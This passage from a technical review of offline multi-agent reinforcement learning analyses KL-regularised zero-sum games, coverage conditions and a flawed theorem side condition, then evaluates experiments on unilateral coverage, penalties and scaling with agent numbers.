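The table gives this bound for three opponents and η = 0.1. The third column gives a smaller bound for games without chance events, and the last column gives the largest η that keeps the general bound at or below e.

| Steps | General bound | No chance events | Largest η for a bound of e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 90 | 4.5 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 1.5 × 10^7 | 20 | 0.0061 |
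| 20 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 403 | 0.0016 |

The exponent grows with the square of H only when an opponent's payoff depends on randomness other than that opponent's own choices. Let V_h be the opponent's regularised value at step h, and Q_h the value of the action the opponent chose. The logarithm of the density ratio at that step is η(Q_h − V_h). Without the other randomness, Q_h is the current reward plus V_{h+1}. The sum over steps then telescopes to η(total reward − V_1), which is at most ηH.

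The ratio can exceed e^{ηH} only if an opponent is repeatedly unlucky. At each step, the opponent picks a rare action that is expected to earn nearly all the remaining reward, but an unlikely transition then leads to a state where only another rare action has any value. The ratios in such games can come arbitrarily close to the general bound, so no smaller constant holds for every game.

But these trajectories are extremely improbable. For three opponents, ten steps and η = 0.1, the KL divergence between the learned and reference trajectory distributions is at most 1.44, whereas the logarithm of the general bound is 16.5. The average squared density ratio, which gave the sharper constant C_avg in one-round games, is at most about 17.

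### ROSE and SOS-MD

The main algorithm in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (ICML 2026) is ROSE (Regularized Offline Sequential Equilibrium), which works backwards from the last step. At each step, ROSE uses least squares to predict the current reward plus the estimated value of the next state. It then solves the resulting one-round regularised game in every state and uses the game's value in the prediction target for the step before.

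The candidate functions must contain the correct target for any next-step values that ROSE might produce. This condition, called completeness, is stronger than requiring the candidates to contain the true value function.

For n recorded trajectories, the theorem bounds the regularised Nash gap by a quantity of order

(ηH⁵ + η³H⁹) · C · log(|Q|/δ) / n,

where C is the D² version of the equilibrium-anchored coefficient, now covering the states and joint actions at every step. In the first term, H² comes from the size of the prediction targets, another H² from carrying errors back from later steps, and H from adding up the steps. The second term has a further factor of H⁴ because a change in one player's policy also changes the other player's best response at earlier steps. At a fixed η, going from one step to ten multiplies the first term by 100,000 and the second by a billion.

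SOS-MD (Sequential Offline Self-play Mirror Descent) replaces the exact solution at each step of the game with T mirror descent updates and keeps the final policies. This adds an optimisation error of order ηH⁴/√T, where H is the number of steps in the game. At a fixed η, a ten-step game can therefore require 10^8 times as many updates as a one-step game to get the same bound on this error.

Having several steps creates a coverage problem that does not arise in the one-round proof. Player 2's learned policy influences which state is reached at step h, and the proof then uses player 1's worst action in that state. Both players have then deviated from the equilibrium, so coverage of unilateral deviations is not enough by itself.

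A lemma deals with this by making η small. If the learned policies are close enough to the equilibrium policies, the density ratio between them over a whole trajectory is at most e. The proof can then replace player 2's learned policy with the equilibrium policy, up to a constant factor, which leaves a unilateral deviation by player 1.

### The side condition rules out every useful case

The lemma requires

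η ≤ 1/(4H²·(1 + η⁻¹·log(1/α))),

where α is the smallest positive probability that either reference policy gives to any action. Multiplying both sides by the bracket gives

η + log(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²).

The right side is at most 0.25. If either reference policy ever mixes two or more actions, α is at most 1/2, so log(1/α) is at least 0.69. The condition then fails for every number of steps and every η.

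The theorem's condition can hold only if both reference policies are deterministic. Regularisation rules out any action the reference policies never take, so each player would have only one permitted action in each state, and the regularised gap would be zero without any data. As printed, the theorem is true but doesn't apply to games in which the players have a choice.

The α term also affects the rate. The theorem's notation hides a factor of (1 + η⁻¹·log(1/α))⁴, which the paper describes as logarithmic in 1/α, but which also grows with 1/η. For η = 0.009 and two equally likely reference actions, the factor is about 37 million.

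Both problems come from bounding player 1's payoff against an arbitrary opponent. Because the game is zero-sum, player 2's KL penalty is added to player 1's payoff. An opponent who always played the action least likely under the reference policy would therefore give player 1 an extra log(1/α)/η at every step. The proof only needs to cover opponents who play an equilibrium or a best response, and they have no reason to play this way.

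Bounding the equilibrium values directly removes α from the lemma. With rewards between 0 and 1, player 1 can follow the reference policy without charge, and player 2's charge can only raise the value, so the equilibrium value is at least 0. By the same argument for player 2, it is at most H − h + 1 at step h. Two policies whose exponents come from values in this range differ by a factor of at most e^{2η(H−h+1)} at that step. Over the whole trajectory, the ratio is at most e^{ηH(H+1)}, which is no more than e if

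η ≤ 1/(H(H+1)).

For ten steps, this allows η up to about 0.009. The proof also uses player 1's best response to the learned player 2, and player 2's KL penalties do count toward player 1's payoff. These penalties are small because the learned policy has an exponential form. For ten steps and η = 0.009, they add at most 0.32 to a payoff of up to 10, and the ratio stays just below e. If ROSE is restricted to functions with values in the corrected range, the factor of 37 million also disappears.

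Two other steps in the proof need changes:

- The proof carries squared errors back through the game with an inequality that at least doubles them at each step. Taken literally, this would make the bound grow exponentially with H. Adding up the errors before squaring them gives the stated power of H.
- The proof combines player 1's worst action at one step with player 2's worst action at a later step, which is not a unilateral deviation. An average over player 1's actions under a policy close to the equilibrium can replace the worst action. The KL divergence between two policies of exponential form is itself an average of this kind, so the rest of the argument still applies.

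With these changes, the 1/n rate appears to hold for η up to about 1/H². At that limit, ηH⁵ is about H³, so the number of trajectories needed for a gap of ε grows like H³/ε, compared with H³/ε² in Cui and Du's bound for unregularised games.

The two gaps measure different things, though, and the regularised gap is easy to reduce when η is this small. A player who deviates from the reference policy while the opponent keeps to it can gain at most ηH²/8 in regularised payoff. When η ≤ 1/(H(H+1)), this is less than 1/8, so the reference policies already have a regularised gap below 0.25 in a game where total rewards can reach H.

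As in one-round games, the loss in plain reward can be much larger. Suppose that at each of ten steps a player chooses between two actions that are equally likely under the reference policy, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. With η = 0.009, the regularised player chooses the better action 50.2 per cent of the time and gets a total reward of about 5.02 out of 10.

### When players have private information

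*Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (October 2026) studies two-player zero-sum games with a single round. Both players see a public context c, and each player i also has a private type x_i, such as how much a bidder values an item in an auction. Player i's policy can depend on c and x_i but not on the other player's type.

The paper's prescriptive coefficient is the equilibrium-anchored coefficient for these restricted policies. If s = (c, x_1, x_2) is the full state, it equals

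min over equilibria π* of max over i, π_i, s, a of ρ(s)·π_i(a_i | c, x_i)·π*_−i(a_−i | c, x_−i) / μ(s, a).

Hiding information can make a dataset much better or much worse. For every K ≥ 3, the paper constructs a game with K types per player in which the coefficient is 4K but rises to 4K² if both players can see everything.

A simpler game shows how this can happen. Player 2 has one of ten equally likely types, and player 1 wins 1 by naming it. Player 2 also chooses among ten actions that have no effect. In the data, both players act uniformly at random. If player 1 can see the type, the equilibrium is to name it every time. That choice and any particular action by player 2 each have probability 1/10 in the data, so the coefficient is 100. If the type is hidden, every guess is equally good, so guessing uniformly is an equilibrium, and its coefficient is 10.

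The paper also shows that the comparison can reverse under other data. This could happen, for example, if the records come from people who could see the type. They would seldom guess wrong, while a player who can't see it guesses wrong nine times in ten.

The coefficient differs because the equilibrium changes. If the non-deviating player's policy is fixed, what the deviating player can see does not affect the coefficient. The coefficient depends on the worst single state and joint action, and the deviating player can produce that joint action by always playing its own part of it, without knowing the other player's type. For the same reason, what the deviating player can see does not affect C_ref when the reference policies are given.

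The one-round KL bound also still holds, because a regularised player chooses according to expected rewards given c and x_i. These expectations lie between 0 and 1 even if the learner has estimated the distribution of types badly, so each opponent's ratio is still at most e^η.

The paper uses pessimism instead of KL regularisation. Its algorithm, PPA-Exact, estimates the rewards and the distribution of types by counting, subtracts a penalty from each reward, and solves a linear program for player 1's policy in each public context. Player 1's loss against a worst-case opponent is at most of order √(C·S·A/n), up to logarithms and a factor for estimating the types, where C is the prescriptive coefficient, S is the number of full states and A is the number of joint actions.

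In the guessing game, this guarantee requires about 3.2 billion records for a gap of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. By comparison, 100,000 records would provide an average of 100 observations for each of the 1,000 combinations of type and joint action. The guarantee requires far more partly because the theorem multiplies the error in the type distribution by the error in the rewards.

The paper's version for general function classes adds the two errors instead. It replaces the linear program with repeated policy updates, and the gap shrinks like 1/√n + 1/√T with n records and T updates. Its coverage coefficient compares squared reward errors. If that coefficient is 10 and there are a million candidates each for the rewards and the type distribution, the reward term needs 19 million records to fall to 0.1, while the type term needs 56,000. With ten actions per player, about 3,700 updates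 reduce the optimisation term to 0.1.

Both guarantees require records of both players' types, although each player sees only their own when acting. The paper suggests auctions and procurement as settings where a central platform has such records. A platform that records only bids would not have them, because a bid does not necessarily reveal how much the bidder values the item.

The theory also covers only one-round games. With more rounds, an action can reveal something about a player's type, so the opponent's beliefs depend on the policy that produced the action. The paper leaves this case to future work.

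### Imperfect-information games with several moves

Poker combines hidden information with several moves. It is an extensive-form game, a tree of decisions and chance events. Chance probabilities cancel in density ratios here too, so only the players' decisions affect the ratios. If the only payoff comes at the end and lies between 0 and 1, each decision multiplies the ratio by at most e^η. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game with at most two decisions per player, one opponent's ratio over a whole hand is therefore at most e^{2η}, or 7.4 for η = 1.

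Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Equilibrium Finding*, train a neural network on recorded play to predict the next state and the rewards, then run an existing equilibrium algorithm on this learned model as if it were the real game. They state a theorem that uniform coverage, meaning data on every legal action in every state, is the minimal coverage assumption that guarantees convergence for this method. If so, unilateral coverage is not enough in general to guarantee that the method converges.

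A one-round zero-sum game shows why. The row player receives the reward in the table, and the data contain every joint action except (a₂, b₂):

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0.5 | ? |

Suppose the missing reward is 0. Then (a₁, b₁) is an equilibrium, and the data cover every unilateral deviation from it. If the model predicts a reward of 1, a₂ looks at least as good as a₁ against either column action. An equilibrium algorithm may then choose a₂, and the column player can reduce the reward from 0.5 to 0 by switching to b₂. A pessimistic learner would instead assume a low reward for the missing joint action and choose a₁.

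The difference between unilateral and uniform coverage largely disappears under KL regularisation. A regularised equilibrium gives positive probability to every action that the reference policies use, so the density-ratio coefficient is finite only if the data cover every joint action those policies can produce. No rewards are then missing for those joint actions, which helps explain why KL-regularised methods can work without pessimism.

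For datasets without uniform coverage, Li and colleagues mix the model-based policy with a behavioural clone of the recorded players. They prove that the best mixture is at least as good as the policy that produced the data if the model and the clone are both well trained. But their algorithm finds that mixture by testing eleven mixing weights in the real game, which a purely offline learner cannot do.

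Newer work on games without hidden information also still assumes uniform coverage. *Constrained Exploitability Descent* (Lu, Zhu and Zhao, 2025) uses this assumption to prove that its offline method converges to a stationary point in two-player zero-sum Markov games with deterministic transitions. The method also constrains the learned policy, which they find does less harm in adversarial games than with a single agent, because the best policy in an adversarial game may itself be random.

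## What have experiments shown about coverage in multi-agent data?

The most direct way to test a coverage condition is to change the dataset while keeping the learning algorithm fixed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this with datasets that contain each player's preference between two recorded games instead of rewards. They proved that covering an equilibrium is not enough in this setting either, but covering every unilateral deviation from it is enough. They then trained agents on datasets with and without such deviations.

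### Datasets with and without unilateral deviations

Three of the four tasks come from the Multi-Agent Particle Environments, a set of simple simulated games. In Spread, the agents try to occupy different landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two agents must reach a landmark that only the other agent knows. In Tag, three predators chase a prey whose policy stays fixed. The fourth is Overcooked, in which two agents cook and serve dishes over 400 steps.

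The datasets mix four kinds of play. In expert play, all agents are fully trained. In rookie play, all are partly trained, and in random play, all act uniformly at random. In unilateral play, one rookie joins a group of experts. Every mix contains 38,400 recorded games for each particle task and 960 for Overcooked. The researchers simulated the preferences from the true returns, fitted a reward function to them and trained the agents on that function. The table gives the average true return, where higher is better.

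| Dataset | Expert : unilateral : rookie : random | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −21.2 | −18.9 | 238.9 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −21.0 | −18.8 | 221.8 |
| Mix-Expert | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −21.0 | −18.8 | 35.3 |
| Pure-Expert | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −21.0 | −29.0 | 3.4 |

Unilateral play made a clear difference only in Overcooked, where it raised the return from 35 to 222. The same change in data raised the return of a second algorithm, MABCQ, from 50 to 215, while a third, MAIQL, scored 0 on both datasets. In Spread, the choice of dataset hardly mattered, and in Reference, adding random play was enough. In Tag, which requires precise movements, the share of expert play mattered more than diversity.

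The Reference result is compatible with the theory because random play also contains unilateral deviations. For example, suppose two players have six actions each in a one-round game, and the expert pair always plays the same joint action. If a quarter of the records are random, every joint action has a probability of at least 1/144, so C* is at most 144. With the Mix-Unilateral proportions and a rookie who acts at random, C* falls to 36. The difference can be much larger in a long game like Overcooked, where random players rarely reach the situations that experts create.

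Another explanation for the poor results on expert data is that comparing two expert games reveals little about what makes a game good. In Reference, the reward function learned from Pure-Expert data had a mean squared error of 2.33 after scaling both true and predicted rewards to have variance 1. An error of 2 on this scale means no correlation, so these predictions were slightly negatively correlated with the true rewards. With either mixed dataset, the error was 1.09, a correlation of about 0.45. More varied data can therefore help by including bad games to compare with good ones, even if missing deviations are not the problem.

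The experiments by Zhang and colleagues can't establish that unilateral coverage is necessary, although the paper says they confirm it. The theorem bounds the Nash gap, while the experiments measure the team's return in cooperative tasks. A team can be at an equilibrium and still have a low return, as when two robots both ignore a box that neither can lift alone. The theorem also assumes linear rewards and an algorithm that searches for the policy with the smallest pessimistic gap, whereas the experiments use neural networks and represent the team's value as a sum of separate values for each agent. The results support including imperfect play in a dataset, especially when the task is long and the learner has to infer the rewards.

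### Changing the strength of the penalty

The same paper tests a penalty on joint actions that are unlikely under the dataset. It trains an imitation model π_b to estimate how likely each joint action is in the dataset, then adds β·log π_b(a | s) to the agents' reward. On average, this lowers their reward by β times the sum of their policy's KL divergence from π_b and its entropy. The results here use the Diversified dataset.

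| β | Spread | Tag | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −22.6 | 4.1 | −19.7 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −22.0 | 4.3 | −19.4 | 0 |
| 1 | −20.8 | 11.0 | −18.9 | 149.5 |
| 10 | −20.5 | 28.9 | −18.3 | 238.9 |
| 100 | −20.4 | 29.5 | −18.5 | 240.0 |

Regularisation was essential in Tag and Overcooked, and strengthening it never did noticeable harm. But the penalty was capped at 10 per step. At β = 100, every joint action with an estimated probability below about 90 per cent incurs the full penalty, so the penalty in the last row is not ten times stronger than in the row above.

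It is also unclear how much the agents learned from the rewards. In Overcooked, the scaled error of the learned reward function was 2.04, so its predictions were almost uncorrelated with the true rewards at individual steps. Zhang and colleagues point out that rewarding the cooking of a dish instead of its serving produces a large error even though the total return is nearly the same. Still, the return was 0 without the penalty, which suggests that much of the agents' performance came from imitation. The paper does not report the return of the imitation model alone, so the effect of imitation cannot be separated from that of the learned rewards.

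### Matching the critic to the reward

Zhan and colleagues tested whether a model with the right interaction rank learns better from limited data. Their one-round game has 50 agents, each of which chooses a number a_i between −1 and 1. Apart from noise, agent i receives

r_i = a_i·(a_1 + … + a_50)/√50.

The reward is a sum of pairwise products, so its interaction rank is 2. The data come from uniformly random play and contain 500 records when the noise ranges from −1 to 1. The learning algorithm, TD3+BC, updates each agent's policy using a critic, a learned estimate of the reward. It also penalises the squared distance between the policy's actions and the recorded actions.

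One experiment compared three kinds of critic. One takes all 50 actions as input without any restriction, one is a sum of pairwise terms, and one sees only the agent's own action. The pairwise critic led to the smallest maximum gain from deviating, by a clear margin. The unrestricted critic came second, although it had a similar number of parameters and could also represent the true reward, and the single-agent critic came last.

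The formula explains why the single-agent critic fails. In the data, the other agents' actions average to zero, so the best this critic can learn, however much data it has, is a_i²/√50. It scores 1 and −1 equally, both above 0, so an agent can't use it to choose the one that matches the others. If the other 49 agents all play 1, an agent that chooses −1 instead of 1 loses 98/√50, or about 13.9.

The pairwise critic's advantage depends on the structure it assumes, and the researchers built the game to have exactly that structure. The experiment doesn't show how such a critic would perform if three agents' actions interacted. It also tests the general idea more than the theorem, because the theorem's coverage coefficient is infinite here. TD3+BC learns deterministic policies, which have an infinite density ratio to uniform data when actions are continuous.

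The maximum gain from deviating is also a lenient measure in this game. A learner that copies the uniformly random play in the data gets a nearly perfect score, because no agent can then gain more than 0.09 by deviating. Yet each agent receives only about 0.05 on average, compared with 7.07 if all of them play 1.

### Why do results get worse with more agents?

Pan, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Plan Better Amid Conservatism*, trained conservative Q-learning on data from a version of Spread with one to five agents. Its improvement over the policy that produced the data shrank sharply as they added agents. Each agent had its own critic, and the penalty applied only to that agent's own unusual actions, so the exponential growth of a penalty on joint actions can't explain the decline.

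The proposed explanation is local optima. A critic's estimated values can have several peaks, and an agent that improves its policy in small steps may climb the nearest peak and stay there. In a cooperative task, one such agent can spoil the result for the whole team. More policy updates per training step did not help. The return was 268 with one update, 279 with five and 264 with twenty, and these differences are within the noise.

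OMAR adds a wider search to conservative Q-learning. It samples candidate actions, moves the samples towards those that the critic rates highly, and pulls the policy towards the best one. Averaged over twelve particle-environment datasets, the normalised score rose from 43.5 to 59.2, where 0 is random play and 100 is expert play. OMAR uses the same data and the same penalty on the critic, so this is good evidence that poor optimisation causes part of the loss in performance. In the Spread task, the gain over conservative Q-learning was much larger with several agents than with one.

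The evidence against poor coverage as another cause of the decline is weaker. Pan and colleagues ran a control in which each agent had its own landmark and was rewarded only for approaching it. Performance no longer declined with more agents, which they take as confirmation that coordination was the problem. But this change also makes coverage easier, because the data need to cover only each agent's own actions. In the cooperative version, a critic that ignores teammates learns values that depend on how they behaved in the data, and these become outdated when the teammates' policies change. The control therefore shows that adding agents does not by itself hurt performance, but not whether the decline came from local optima or from this kind of distribution shift.

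Zhang and colleagues also found a decline in Spread with larger groups. The table gives returns per agent.

| Agents | Mix-Unilateral data | Pure-Expert data | Random play | Advantage of Mix-Unilateral over random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −31.1 | −31.7 | −50.8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | −28.3 | −28.8 | −36.9 | 8.7 |
| 6 | −26.9 | −27.2 | −28.6 | 1.6 |
| 7 | −25.5 | −26.3 | −23.6 | −1.9 |

With seven agents, the learned policies did worse than random play. Unilateral data improved the return by at most 0.8 at any group size, so a lack of such data is unlikely to be the main reason for the poor results. Training took longer to converge with more agents, and the experiments used the default settings throughout, which may account for some of the decline.

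### Replacing only some agents' actions

Jin and Montana compared SPaCQL with six other methods on three particle tasks and on Half-Cheetah, in which several agents control the joints of a running robot. Each task has four datasets. Pan and colleagues originally built the datasets used in most of these comparisons. Random data come from an untrained policy, medium data from a partly trained one, and expert data from a fully trained one. Medium-replay data contain everything recorded during training up to the medium level.

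SPaCQL scored highest on 10 of the 16 datasets, including all the random and medium-replay ones but none of the expert ones. The closest comparison is CFCQL, the counterfactual method of Shao and colleagues, which changes one agent's action at a time in its penalty but not in its training targets. The table shows SPaCQL's normalised score minus CFCQL's.

| Dataset | Cooperative navigation | Predator-prey | World | Half-Cheetah |
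|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +16.0 | +10.9 | +26.3 | +4.1 |
| Medium-replay | +19.7 | +3.9 | +31.8 | +6.6 |
| Medium | +13.6 | −6.6 | +4.3 | −10.2 |
| Expert | −0.1 | −7.0 | −7.4 | −8.0 |

Jin and Montana attribute this pattern to independence, because their theory assumes that the agents in the data acted independently, as random agents do. But the expert data should satisfy the assumption too. Each expert follows its own policy and sees only its own observations, so the experts' actions are independent once the state is known. Medium-replay data are more likely to violate the assumption, because they mix many stages of training. If one agent acts like a beginner, the others probably come from the same early stage. Yet SPaCQL's average gains were largest on these data. A better explanation may be that SPaCQL benefits from data with a wide variety of actions, whether or not the agents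 chose them independently.

A simpler version of SPaCQL, which always replaces exactly one agent's action, accounts for 15.5 of the 16.0 points gained on random data in cooperative navigation and 21.9 of the 26.3 points in World. On medium-replay data, it accounts for less than a third of the gain in both tasks. The rest comes from features that only the full method has, such as adjusting the number of replaced actions to the uncertainty of the estimates. SPaCQL also trains ten value networks and uses their lowest estimate, a form of pessimism that could raise scores without any partial replacement. The scores for the other methods come from earlier papers, so the comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of partial replacement.

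The same results also show the effect of changing the penalty. MACQL, which penalises unusual joint actions, averages 39.6 over the 16 datasets. CFCQL, which penalises one agent's actions at a time, averages 80.1, and SPaCQL, which changes the training targets, averages 86.2. Changing the penalty made a much larger difference than changing the training targets. The experiments did not vary the number of agents within a task, so they do not test whether distribution shift grows linearly with the number of agents.

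### Missing measurements of C_ref and C_shift

None of these four experimental papers reports a density ratio for its datasets. Jin and Montana come closest by measuring how much their ten value networks disagree. On random data in cooperative navigation, the networks disagreed less with partial replacement than with CFCQL. On expert data, disagreement was similar for the two methods during most of training. Disagreement can indicate poor coverage, but it is not a coverage coefficient, because all ten networks may make the same mistake about an action missing from the data.

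The 2026 work on KL-regularised games provides little experimental evidence. Chen and Zhang's paper on general-sum games and their paper on fast rates include no experiments in their main texts. There, Chen and Zhang do not estimate C_ref for any dataset or compare C_shift with the density ratios of learned policies. The abstract of *Beyond Pessimism* describes only theoretical guarantees and algorithms.

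Simulated games would be a good place to start, because the researchers who generate the data can log every agent's action probabilities. They could then calculate C_ref directly and compare the learned opponents' density ratios with C_shift across different values of η and numbers of players.
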